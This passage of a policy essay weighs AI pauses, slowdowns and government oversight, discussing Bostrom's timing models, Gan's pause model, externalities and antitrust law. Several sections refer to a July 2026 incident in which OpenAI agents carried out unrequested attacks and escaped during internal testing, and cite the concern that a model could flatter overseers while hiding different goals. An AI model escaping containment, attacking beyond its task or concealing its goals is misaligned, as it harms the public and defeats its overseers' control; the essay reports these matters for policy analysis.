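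A careful developer might also do some good by slowing down alone. Grace built a simple model of a race between two developers, in which each divides its effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, the rival does no safety work, and the careful developer can make its own AI fully safe only by giving up all chance of finishing first. Half of its safety work also helps the rival. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival is somewhat more likely to use a powerful AI badly. In the model, the careful developer does better to put everything into safety than to race, though most people would probably tell it to race. The rival then wins with an AI that is half safe, which is less dangerous than a winning AI with no safety work behind it.

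The result depends heavily on the rival using what the careful developer publishes. If the rival ignored all of it, slowing down alone would give the rival the lead. Grace concluded from her models only that it is far from obvious whether to go faster or slower in a race, and her example supports that.

### Learning from systems while they are weak

Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they correct its failures and try again. Belrose argued that a pause would interrupt this process for AI. Researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She compared a pause to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general AI to study and relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. In her view, their work achieved little and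 left the field with misleading ideas. She cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as one example. Another participant, Daniel Filan, objected that Bostrom had got some things right and had described something like the direction of modern alignment research.

Belrose also doubted that anyone could stop capabilities research while alignment research continued. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots better behaved and more useful. If most alignment methods also make models more useful, a strict pause would rule out many of the experiments it was meant to allow time for.

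She opposed a pause partly because she was optimistic about alignment. She argued that most children grow up reasonably decent even though parents can't see or adjust the connections in their brains, while developers can read and change every connection in an artificial neural network, and training adjusts them directly. She thought training would almost certainly weaken any secret plan to harm people, because such a plan doesn't help a model earn good ratings. Critics including Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes replied that a model could learn to say nice things to the people in charge of it while keeping different goals.

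The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 counts against Belrose's optimism. Developers had been refining their training methods for three years, and OpenAI's agents still carried out attacks that nobody had requested. The incident shows that a developer can make a chatbot polite and still fail to control a large group of agents working on a long task, though it doesn't prove that the agents had been hiding their goals during training.

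The same incident supports her argument about learning. GPT-4 couldn't have worked in such a swarm, so if the world had stopped at GPT-4, researchers would have learned about this behaviour only in theory. But there would also have been no such swarms to fear, and the missing knowledge would matter only when development resumed.

This objection is much stronger against a halt than against a slower pace. If new models arrive every six months instead of every three, researchers have twice as long to study each one before the next replaces it. Carlsmith favours repeated checks, under which researchers would keep getting stronger models, but less often. He would adjust the standards if unapproved projects began to catch up.

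Society learns from real systems too. Schools, banks and police forces can adapt to a new AI ability only after they encounter it, and if several years of progress arrive together, they have to adapt to all of it at once. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted by Conjecture, argued that if developers had not used human feedback to make models more helpful, people would have kept underestimating them and the eventual change would have been more abrupt. But most of this learning comes from using models, so a halt to training that left existing models on sale would preserve much of it. Keeping a finished model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos for several months, gives the public less chance to learn while capabilities keep advancing.

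### Using up political support

A government may get only one chance to stop AI development. Suppose it halts frontier training for a year because it expects the next model to help terrorists build a biological weapon. Companies lose a lot of money, and the next model turns out to be harmless. The minister responsible loses her job, and when a dangerous model is close, her successor doesn't dare to try again. Something similar could happen even if the minister was right, since voters can't see a catastrophe she prevented.

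Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, compared calls for a pause to the position of NIMBYs, people who resist building near their own homes. NIMBYs usually say they support new housing, as long as it is affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife. Each condition sounds reasonable, but together they can stop anyone from building. Voters might likewise see a pause with demanding conditions for lifting it as disguised opposition to AI.

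Belrose predicted that the decision to lift a pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed out that some supposedly temporary moratoria had become permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests. If companies expect a one-year pause to last for decades, they have more reason to fight it from the beginning.

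Some people also feared that campaigning for a slowdown would turn AI researchers against the people who worry about safety. Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, thought the researchers would come to see those people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace replied that the researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that the median researcher in a survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10%. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter later showed that she was largely right about this.

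Experience since 2023 suggests that an early call for a pause doesn't necessarily reduce later support for one. The open letter failed to produce a pause, and the stronger models that followed did not cause a catastrophe, so critics could fairly call it a false alarm. Support inside the companies grew anyway. But the letter barely affected the industry, while a real halt would have hurt it badly and probably provoked a much stronger reaction. The danger of backlash is a reason to be careful about when to impose a slowdown and how to justify it, but it is a much weaker argument against preparing for one.

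### AI as a normal technology

All these objections come from people who take the danger of catastrophe seriously. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the reasoning behind that concern. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people found uses for them and reorganised their work. Before a better model can transform a hospital, the hospital has to buy a product built on it, test it, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. It will be especially slow where errors could kill patients. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these delays to give people time to notice problems and keep control.

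They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do only what its access to money, machines and other systems allows, and people can limit that access and monitor how the system uses it. They think the best defences against misuse are usually outside the model. An email provider can block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and a company can repair its software whichever tool found the flaw.

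If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, restraint looks much less attractive. Carlsmith's arithmetic counts against even a short delay if the risk from AI is small enough. Narayanan and Kapoor would not put a number on the risk themselves, since they consider such estimates too unreliable to guide policy.

They recommend resilience rather than restraint, which means making society better able to withstand shocks and recover from them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists a free press and equitable labour markets among the foundations to protect, and calls resilience the best defence against catastrophic risks as well. He contrasts it with nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who has powerful AI, which he thinks makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". If only a few companies have a model that is good at hacking, most hospitals don't face attacks from it and don't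 improve their defences. If someone then steals or copies the model, those hospitals all become vulnerable at once. This resembles the overhang argument, except that here society's lack of preparation builds up.

Narayanan's slides recommend promoting "diffusion, not innovation", which means helping people use existing AI through training, AI literacy and open data. He does not argue for faster frontier development. His position is closer to indifference about its pace, combined with a wish for faster adoption.

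Resilience works best against harms that start small and recur, because defenders learn from each attack. It offers less protection against a first disaster so large that nobody recovers, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover, which is what supporters of restraint worry about most. Both sides would welcome some measures. For example, a hospital that repairs its software is safer from both criminals and rogue AI agents, whichever side is right about superintelligence.

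The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's own figures on how its researchers use AI agents. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning was a tiny share of the work researchers handed over, and people still set the priorities. OpenAI has better access to these tools than almost anyone and strong reasons to use them. If its agents still need this much help, most organisations will probably take longer to hand work over to theirs.

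But adoption inside the AI companies has been fast. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now dealt with most of them. Claude is also doing a growing share of Anthropic's research. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could hold for hospitals but not for AI laboratories, where the users are experts, the work is already digital and few rules restrict adoption. Recursive self-improvement would happen in the laboratories, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay it.

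The Hugging Face incident is also open to both readings. If Hammond is right to blame poor isolation and monitoring, AI looks like a normal technology with ordinary engineering faults. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on people limiting what AI systems can reach, and a leading AI developer failed to do this with its own agents.

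## The case that timing matters more than speed

Some people think the timing of an AI slowdown matters more than its length. They want development to go quickly while models are weak and to slow down as models approach dangerous abilities, because they expect a year of delay at that stage to improve safety more than a year of delay earlier on. People who argue about slowing AI down often overlook this difference and treat a year of delay as equally useful whenever it comes.

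Suppose a country can accept only one year of delay, and the first dangerous model would otherwise have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A year of safety research lowers that risk by a twentieth while models are weak, but by half once researchers can study something close to the dangerous model. Delaying early therefore cuts the risk to 19%, while delaying late cuts it to 10%.

### Why a late year may be worth more

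The main reason to slow down late rather than early is that late models resemble the dangerous ones. Researchers can test whether their methods work on such models and use the models as assistants. A company can spend extra months correcting a particular model's faults only once that model exists. Governments would also have clearer evidence of danger by then, which should make it easier to agree on a slowdown and what it should cover.

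Amodei uses this reasoning to explain why he rejects the pause that the open letter proposed in 2023 but favours pacing now. He thinks nobody in 2023 had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

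A six-month pause in 2023 would probably have delayed every later model by about six months. Researchers would have had more time to study GPT-4, but no extra time to study the agents of 2026. If they could learn little from GPT-4, the pause would not have helped alignment research much.

Amodei's argument is weaker against the other benefits a pause might have had. A parliament does not need a powerful model to train inspectors or draft a law, and a pause would have given it six more months to do so before the Hugging Face incident. Amodei is also judging with hindsight. In 2023 nobody could be sure how many years away dangerous models were, so a pause might have been a sensible precaution even though it now looks premature.

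### Preparing to slow down

A late slowdown depends on what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes" early. If dangerous models arrive before the brakes are ready, the planned slowdown won't happen.

People who want a late slowdown can accept this, and Amodei's plan begins with this kind of preparation. Anthropic has committed to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any later promise to slow down.

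Even a prepared government will find it difficult to recognise the right moment to slow AI development. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR's measurements suggest, a government that acts a year late will face models able to handle tasks eight times as long as it expected. The temptation to continue will also be greatest near the end, when each new model is worth most to its developer. Someone who doubts that governments would act in time has a reason to prefer slower progress throughout, even if slowing the early months adds less safety.

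### How much risk would be worth taking?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* helped start the debate about AI risk, has worked out the best date to launch a superintelligence under various assumptions. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

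His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would permanently lower everyone's yearly risk of death to about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, a person would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

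If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years of life after a launch. That is more than the 40 years they could expect without superintelligence whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This result depends heavily on the assumption of radical life extension. If superintelligence gave survivors only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

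Few people would have to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In his basic timing model, people face a constant yearly risk of death *m*₀ before the launch and a much smaller one, *m*₁, after it succeeds. The chance that a launch at time *t* kills everyone is *p*(*t*) = *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*), where *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The average person can then expect to live for

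(1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁ years.

The first part is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Their sum is highest when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk is already lower than that, waiting only leads to more deaths.

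Applying the formula to a starting risk of 50% gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, people die of other causes faster than the launch becomes safer. If it lowers the risk by 90% a year, most of the danger is gone within two years, so waiting longer gains little. Rates of progress in between justify the longest waits. But if the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice is never to launch.

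Other assumptions change the best waiting time, but most don't lead to very long delays. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before it, the best wait in the 10% row rises from 9.4 years to 11.3, because a distant gain of many centuries counts for less. A large improvement in the quality of life after launch brings the launch date forward, but only until the later life is very attractive. After that, the best date depends mainly on the chance of reaching that life. Bostrom also finds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier date than young, comfortable people, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

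### The answer depends on whose interests count

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who exist anyway count. On an impersonal view, possible future people also count, so human extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* describes intuitions that support each view. Future lives could contain the joy, knowledge and love that make present lives valuable, which seems a good reason to care whether they happen. But not creating someone who would have had a good life makes no existing person worse off.

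The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any of these papers. Suppose launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of ending in extinction, and safety research reduces that chance at a rate of *g* = 10% a year, so the chance after *t* years is *p*(*t*) = 0.2*e*^(−0.1*t*). While the world waits, it faces some other danger at a rate of *m* a year. The chance of surviving the wait and then launching successfully is *e*^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

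The best date is when the rate of change of this expression's logarithm, −*mt* + ln(1 − *p*), is zero, which happens when *p*/(1 − *p*) = *m*/*g*. Until then, another year of research adds more to the chance of success than the other danger takes away, and after that it adds less.

On an impersonal view, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction from causes such as nuclear war. If *m* is 0.1%, the best time to launch is when *p*/(1 − *p*) reaches 0.01, which takes about 30 years. The chance of a good outcome rises from 80% to 96%.

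On a person-affecting view, *m* is an individual's yearly chance of dying. If that is 2.5%, which corresponds to an average of 40 years left, the best time to launch is when *p*/(1 − *p*) falls to 0.25. It is already 0.25 when *p* is 20%, so the best choice is to launch immediately. Waiting 30 years would cut an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to 47%. The two answers are 30 years apart even though both sides agree on how dangerous AI is and how quickly research makes it safer.

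Binder proposed a very similar model in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best moment to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background danger. By the same arithmetic, governments could disagree about when to launch. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war would want to launch after about eight years, at a 9% risk of extinction, while one that felt secure would still want to wait.

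The person-affecting answer is sensitive to the assumed death rate. Bostrom's figure of 2.5% a year spreads people's deaths evenly over time, but most people are young and will die decades from now. Carlsmith's figure of 0.75% reflects how many people die each year, and with it the best wait in the example is ten and a half years instead of none. His figure somewhat overcorrects, because the death rate will rise as the population ages, but Bostrom's constant rate overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting.

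Even a little concern for future generations also changes the result a lot. In the 5% row of the table, the best wait for people now alive is 8.8 years, giving them an average of about 774 years of life. Waiting 20 years would reduce that average by about 8% but cut the risk of extinction at launch from 32% to 18%. Many people who care mainly about themselves and their families might accept that trade.

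On an impersonal view, delaying AI is worthwhile only up to a point. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a year's delay is probably beneficial while AI is the largest danger ahead. But if alignment research has diminishing returns, another year of delay will eventually reduce AI risk by less than it increases the risk from other technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. That point would come sooner if those technologies were advancing quickly, and later if governments could slow them down too.

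Some people reject the impersonal argument for delay. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces it to Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste*, and objects to judging AI by a different framework from the one people use for housing policy, medical decisions or war. But ordinary policy analysis would already count the deaths of eight billion people as an enormous loss. Rejecting the impersonal view therefore makes delay less valuable, but it doesn't show that haste is right.

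### Criticism of Bostrom's paper

Bostrom's paper shocked the mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects most strongly to the paper's omission of future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while keeping the option of saying that he had only explored one perspective.

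Bostrom states the restriction in both the title and the text, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He has since told critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may form part of a more plausible view. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Most budgets fit that description fairly well, but it doesn't follow that present citizens are indifferent to extinction.

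Häggström's second complaint is that Bostrom counts people's years of life and well-being instead of asking what they want. Häggström expects the average person would think it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom does consider that people care about each other, and argues that the effects roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young might accept an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But this covers only people now alive, so the calculation leaves out any wish for humanity to continue.

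Häggström also asks who would have the right to take the gamble. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement might be too strict, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom does not discuss consent. Calculating what benefits people on average can't settle whether a few companies may impose the risk on them.

Other critics have pointed out that the 97% rule treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Both leave the same average life expectancy, yet almost nobody would kill most of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years. People may object partly because this treats the dead and the survivors so unequally. Bostrom has replied that the rule shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. His reply is reasonable,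 but it implies that the 97% figure is a poor guide to policy.

Bostrom says that if people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years to launch superintelligence. A larger gap in his argument is that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. If AI well short of superintelligence could produce that breakthrough, much of his case for hurrying would disappear.

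### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's more elaborate model divides the future into a period before AGI exists and a period when a developer has AGI but has not fully deployed it. He expects moderate safety progress in the first period. Once the system is finished, he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, because researchers can examine the system directly and use it to help with their work. He then expects fast progress for about another year, moderate progress for several years, and very slow progress after that, because only the hardest problems will be left.

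In this model, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years after AGI becomes possible and then deploy it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several scenarios it is even best to speed up AGI development, so that the period of rapid safety progress starts sooner.

The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time, so one result is weak evidence, but repeated failures are a strong reason to keep working. The best plan in this version is to respond to the test results rather than set a fixed date, which won't help if the people in charge ignore those results.

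The argument for taking care at the end is stronger than the argument for moving quickly at the start. A year of delay may well be worth more late than early, but that justifies hurrying early only if delay is harmful or the total amount of delay is limited. On an impersonal view, an early year of delay that lowered the risk from 20% to 19% would still be worth more than ten times the 0.1% danger of waiting. Someone who holds that view and faces no rivals should want both years of delay. Bostrom recommends speed early on largely because he gives so much weight to the people who would die in the meantime.

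### A model that favours pausing earlier

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan reaches a different conclusion about when to pause. The paper models an 18-month period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. In the model, developing AI at full speed through this period carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project and reflect its judgments, not measurements of the real danger.

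In Gan's model, safety knowledge protects every AI model developed after its discovery, so earlier discoveries protect more of them. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. By about the last month of the 18-month period, starting the same kind of pause makes things worse, because the existing AI model is already dangerous to operate and little development remains for the new knowledge to protect.

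Gan then changes the assumptions in the direction Bostrom suggests. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, the best date to start the pause does not change. If instead half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later models, the best date moves only to month 2.1. When both are true, which is the case most favourable to waiting, it moves to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, only about three percentage points below the 30% left by pausing immediately.

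This does not justify the 2023 pause, because Gan starts counting from AI that has fully automated software engineering. Such AI would be much more advanced than GPT-4 and more capable than OpenAI's agents were in September 2026, when they still needed human help with many longer tasks. Gan and Amodei could both be right that 2023 was too early to pause.

Gan and Bostrom disagree about what happens during a late pause. Bostrom mostly treats the finished system as something researchers can safely study while other dangers continue, although he allows that near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous. Gan assumes that an advanced model is dangerous for as long as it operates. The Hugging Face incident supports this assumption, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them internally. A late pause is therefore much more attractive if developers can reliably contain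 the system they are studying.

Gan also estimates how much customers would lose from a delay. In one plan, a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, then carries out the development it would have done at full speed. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after the year, work that would have taken half of it takes only an eighth, and the rest goes to safety research. Customers get no AI services for two and a half years and lose 13% of the services' value over five years. If safety research is more productive, seven and a half months of learning is enough to meet the same limits on risk and delay, and the loss falls to about 4%.

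### What models of economic growth add

Economists have studied a similar choice for whole societies. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, in which inventors can work on either ordinary technology or safety technology. A larger economy creates more danger each year. But as people get richer, they care more about staying alive and spend more on safety, so the danger eventually falls. Faster growth can therefore improve humanity's chances by shortening the dangerous period.

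For example, a society that faces a 2% yearly risk for 50 years has a 36% chance of surviving. If faster growth raised the risk to 3% but ended the danger after 25 years, its chance would be 47%. If growth raised the yearly risk to 5%, the chance would be 28%. Faster growth also lowers the chance of survival if richer societies fail to spend the extra money on safety. The result concerns general wealth, whereas faster AI development might bring dangerous systems before the world became rich enough to protect itself.

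Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell later separated risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with each advance, a distinction Gan also uses. If each advance carries a fixed risk, spreading the advances over more years doesn't reduce their total risk, and the risk of living with existing systems keeps adding up. In Gan's model, slower development without safety research therefore makes a catastrophe more likely. A slowdown helps only if people use the time to make later advances or existing systems safer.

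In 2024, Charles Jones modeled a different choice, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. The planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces death rates, because longer life loses its value more slowly than extra consumption does.

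*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a similar result for an extinction risk that rises with consumption. The result depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is above one, even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount of well-being. If θ is two, a person gains as much from doubling their consumption once as from all later growth. The planner then tolerates very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. When θ is one or lower, the planner tolerates much more risk, and faster growth makes AI more attractive. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI could therefore still disagree about speed because they value extra wealth differently.

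Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast to adopt a transformative technology while society is still learning about its harms. Such learning is a reason to start cautiously and expand use as the evidence becomes reassuring, but a weaker one if people can easily undo the harm or if small-scale use reveals nothing about the dangers of large-scale use. In a 2026 paper that Gan cites, Koh and Sanguanmoo found that a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best guarantee against the worst case. Their result, like Bostrom's model with safety tests, supports a rule that tightens or relaxes with the evidence.

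### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom's models assume that someone can choose the launch date freely. In practice nobody can, and Bostrom lists many ways in which an attempt to pause could do harm. Some resemble the objections that Belrose and others made in 2023, including a sudden jump when the pause ends. Bostrom also warns that if a pause exempted national security, AI development could move into military projects, with less outside scrutiny and more interest in destructive uses. Strict enforcement could require so much surveillance that a country, or the whole world, became more totalitarian.

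A pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. People often put off an unpleasant step day after day. If the people in charge of the launch were always healthy and middle-aged, each group might prefer to leave the risk to its successors. Bostrom considers an indefinite delay like this more likely under a single international authority than among competing companies.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely each of these possibilities is. He also mentions that calls for a pause could do good even if they failed, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

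Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it may be too short, because leads currently last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but would be harder to end, especially if it came from a political movement against AI rather than a practical judgment about safety.

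A strictly enforced international ban might never end, while a weakly enforced one would leave only the least cooperative countries developing AI. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China if neither is clearly ahead when dangerous systems are close. Both could stop large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

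## The case for more government involvement

Most plans for slowing AI down need a government, because only a government can give orders to every developer in a country. But not everyone who wants more government involvement wants slower progress, and some arguments for involvement apply at any speed. The simplest is that AI companies would pay for only a small part of the damage if something went badly wrong.

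### Who pays for a catastrophe

A hypothetical company worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model three months early. The early release adds a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion, so on average it costs the world $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own average loss is at most $1 billion, and it profits by going ahead. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, which is a standard reason for governments to tax or regulate an activity.

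Courts correct some externalities by making careless companies pay for the harm they cause. This works badly for catastrophes, because no company could pay $100 trillion in damages and no one would be alive to sue after human extinction. Zvi calls liability a vital tool that isn't enough on its own. Amodei, whom he quotes, wants regulation as well as lawsuits, and doesn't think following the regulations should alone protect a company from being sued.

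Executives would also die in the worst catastrophes, which gives them some reason to take care, but each would lose only one of the eight billion lives at risk. A more serious weakness of the argument is that outsiders also receive many of the benefits of AI. If a model helps to cure a cancer, its developer receives only a small part of what the cure is worth to patients. In the example, the early release would still be good for the world if three extra months with the model were worth more than $80 billion to everyone else. Companies therefore take too much risk only when the harm they don't bear is larger than the benefit they don't receive. That is most plausible for models that could cause a catastrophe, so the argument is much stronger for strict rules on those models than for rules on AI in general.

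### Competitors who can't slow down alone

A company that cared about every possible victim might still hurry if it expected a less careful rival to overtake it. Fishing crews have a similar problem. They may all want to leave enough fish to breed, but a crew that stops early only leaves more for the others, so governments set quotas.

A company that slows down by itself gains only as much time as its lead allows. Carlsmith considers solving such problems one of the basic functions of a state. He accepts that governments may regulate flight, medicines, banking and nuclear power too heavily. He still thinks that a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to make at least as detailed a safety case as a nuclear power station does, which is far more than AI companies have to do now.

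Both leading American developers describe their position in this way. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones, while Anthropic has chosen 14 days for itself. The coordination argument predicts this gap, since a company acting alone will do less than it thinks everyone should do. But the same gap would appear if Anthropic simply found it easier to recommend long waits than to accept them.

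### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Companies could try to solve the problem by agreement, but American competition law may forbid it. Lawfare explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement among AI companies to stop developing certain systems is a hard case.

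*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, including one for joint research, offer only partial protection. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) also thinks the law might prevent a coordinated pause, even one that outsiders could verify.

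Competition officials are less worried about antitrust law and more suspicious of the companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern.

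The lawyers and the officials may both be right, because "cooperation on safety" covers very different things. A 2014 policy statement reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. By analogy, OpenAI could probably tell Google how its agents escaped. But Mondaq points out that the statement does not settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Two companies that agreed not to train a stronger model before June would take a much larger legal risk.

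Some senators tried to use the annual defence bill to exempt AI companies from antitrust law (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have resisted the idea because it might strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. A law that directly set the pace of AI development would avoid much of this dispute, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with each other, and legislators would choose the terms. The conflict with competition law is therefore a better reason to pass binding rules than to grant an exemption.

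### Testing, theft and treaties

A government can require AI companies to give outside testers access, as bank regulators do when they place supervisors inside banks. When access is voluntary, a company can later withdraw it. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-level access, but Zvi reports that neither has fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Compulsory tests can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would evaluate every frontier model before release. The center could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the center did not finish the evaluation by the deadline. An agency with too few staff would miss many deadlines, so the strength of the rule would depend on the agency's budget.

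Governments also have a part in protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. Companies can do much of this work themselves. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems while its next model was on hold. But a company can't arrest another country's spies, and it may not know what its own government knows about them. Anthropic therefore wants developers to share details of their security with a government agency on request, and to have a way to report attempts at distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

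Treaties need governments on both sides. Carlsmith mentions the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as existing ways for states to restrain each other. Neither has the power over countries that a government has over companies, and he doubts that a world government with such power would be desirable. The AI Futures Project had imagined an international agreement coming before serious domestic regulation, but now thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation. A government that already inspects its own laboratories would at least know how to do the inspections it was asking of other countries.

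### Who should decide

If a few executives choose how much risk to take with everyone's lives, the people at risk have no say, even when the executives choose well. Häggström demands worldwide consent to superintelligence for the same reason. Two AI executives partly agree. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and Altman says that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than humans to let AI become.

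Societies usually decide through elections. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks voters in the November midterms sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". But the same country elected a president who dismisses calls for regulation, and anyone who relies on democratic legitimacy has to count that result too. Most of the people at risk also can't vote in American elections, so someone in India or Brazil has no more influence over American law than over OpenAI.

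Legitimacy is therefore a reason for public institutions to make these decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that the decisions will be safe. Amodei worries that soon neither governments nor companies will be safe to trust with full control of AI, and he wants each to limit the other.

### From disclosure to the power to block

Amodei has called for stricter rules as AI models have improved. In 2023 and 2024, he thought nobody understood the risks well enough to write detailed laws, so Anthropic later supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He wanted these to resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's rules, which require new types of aircraft to pass technical tests before airlines can use them.

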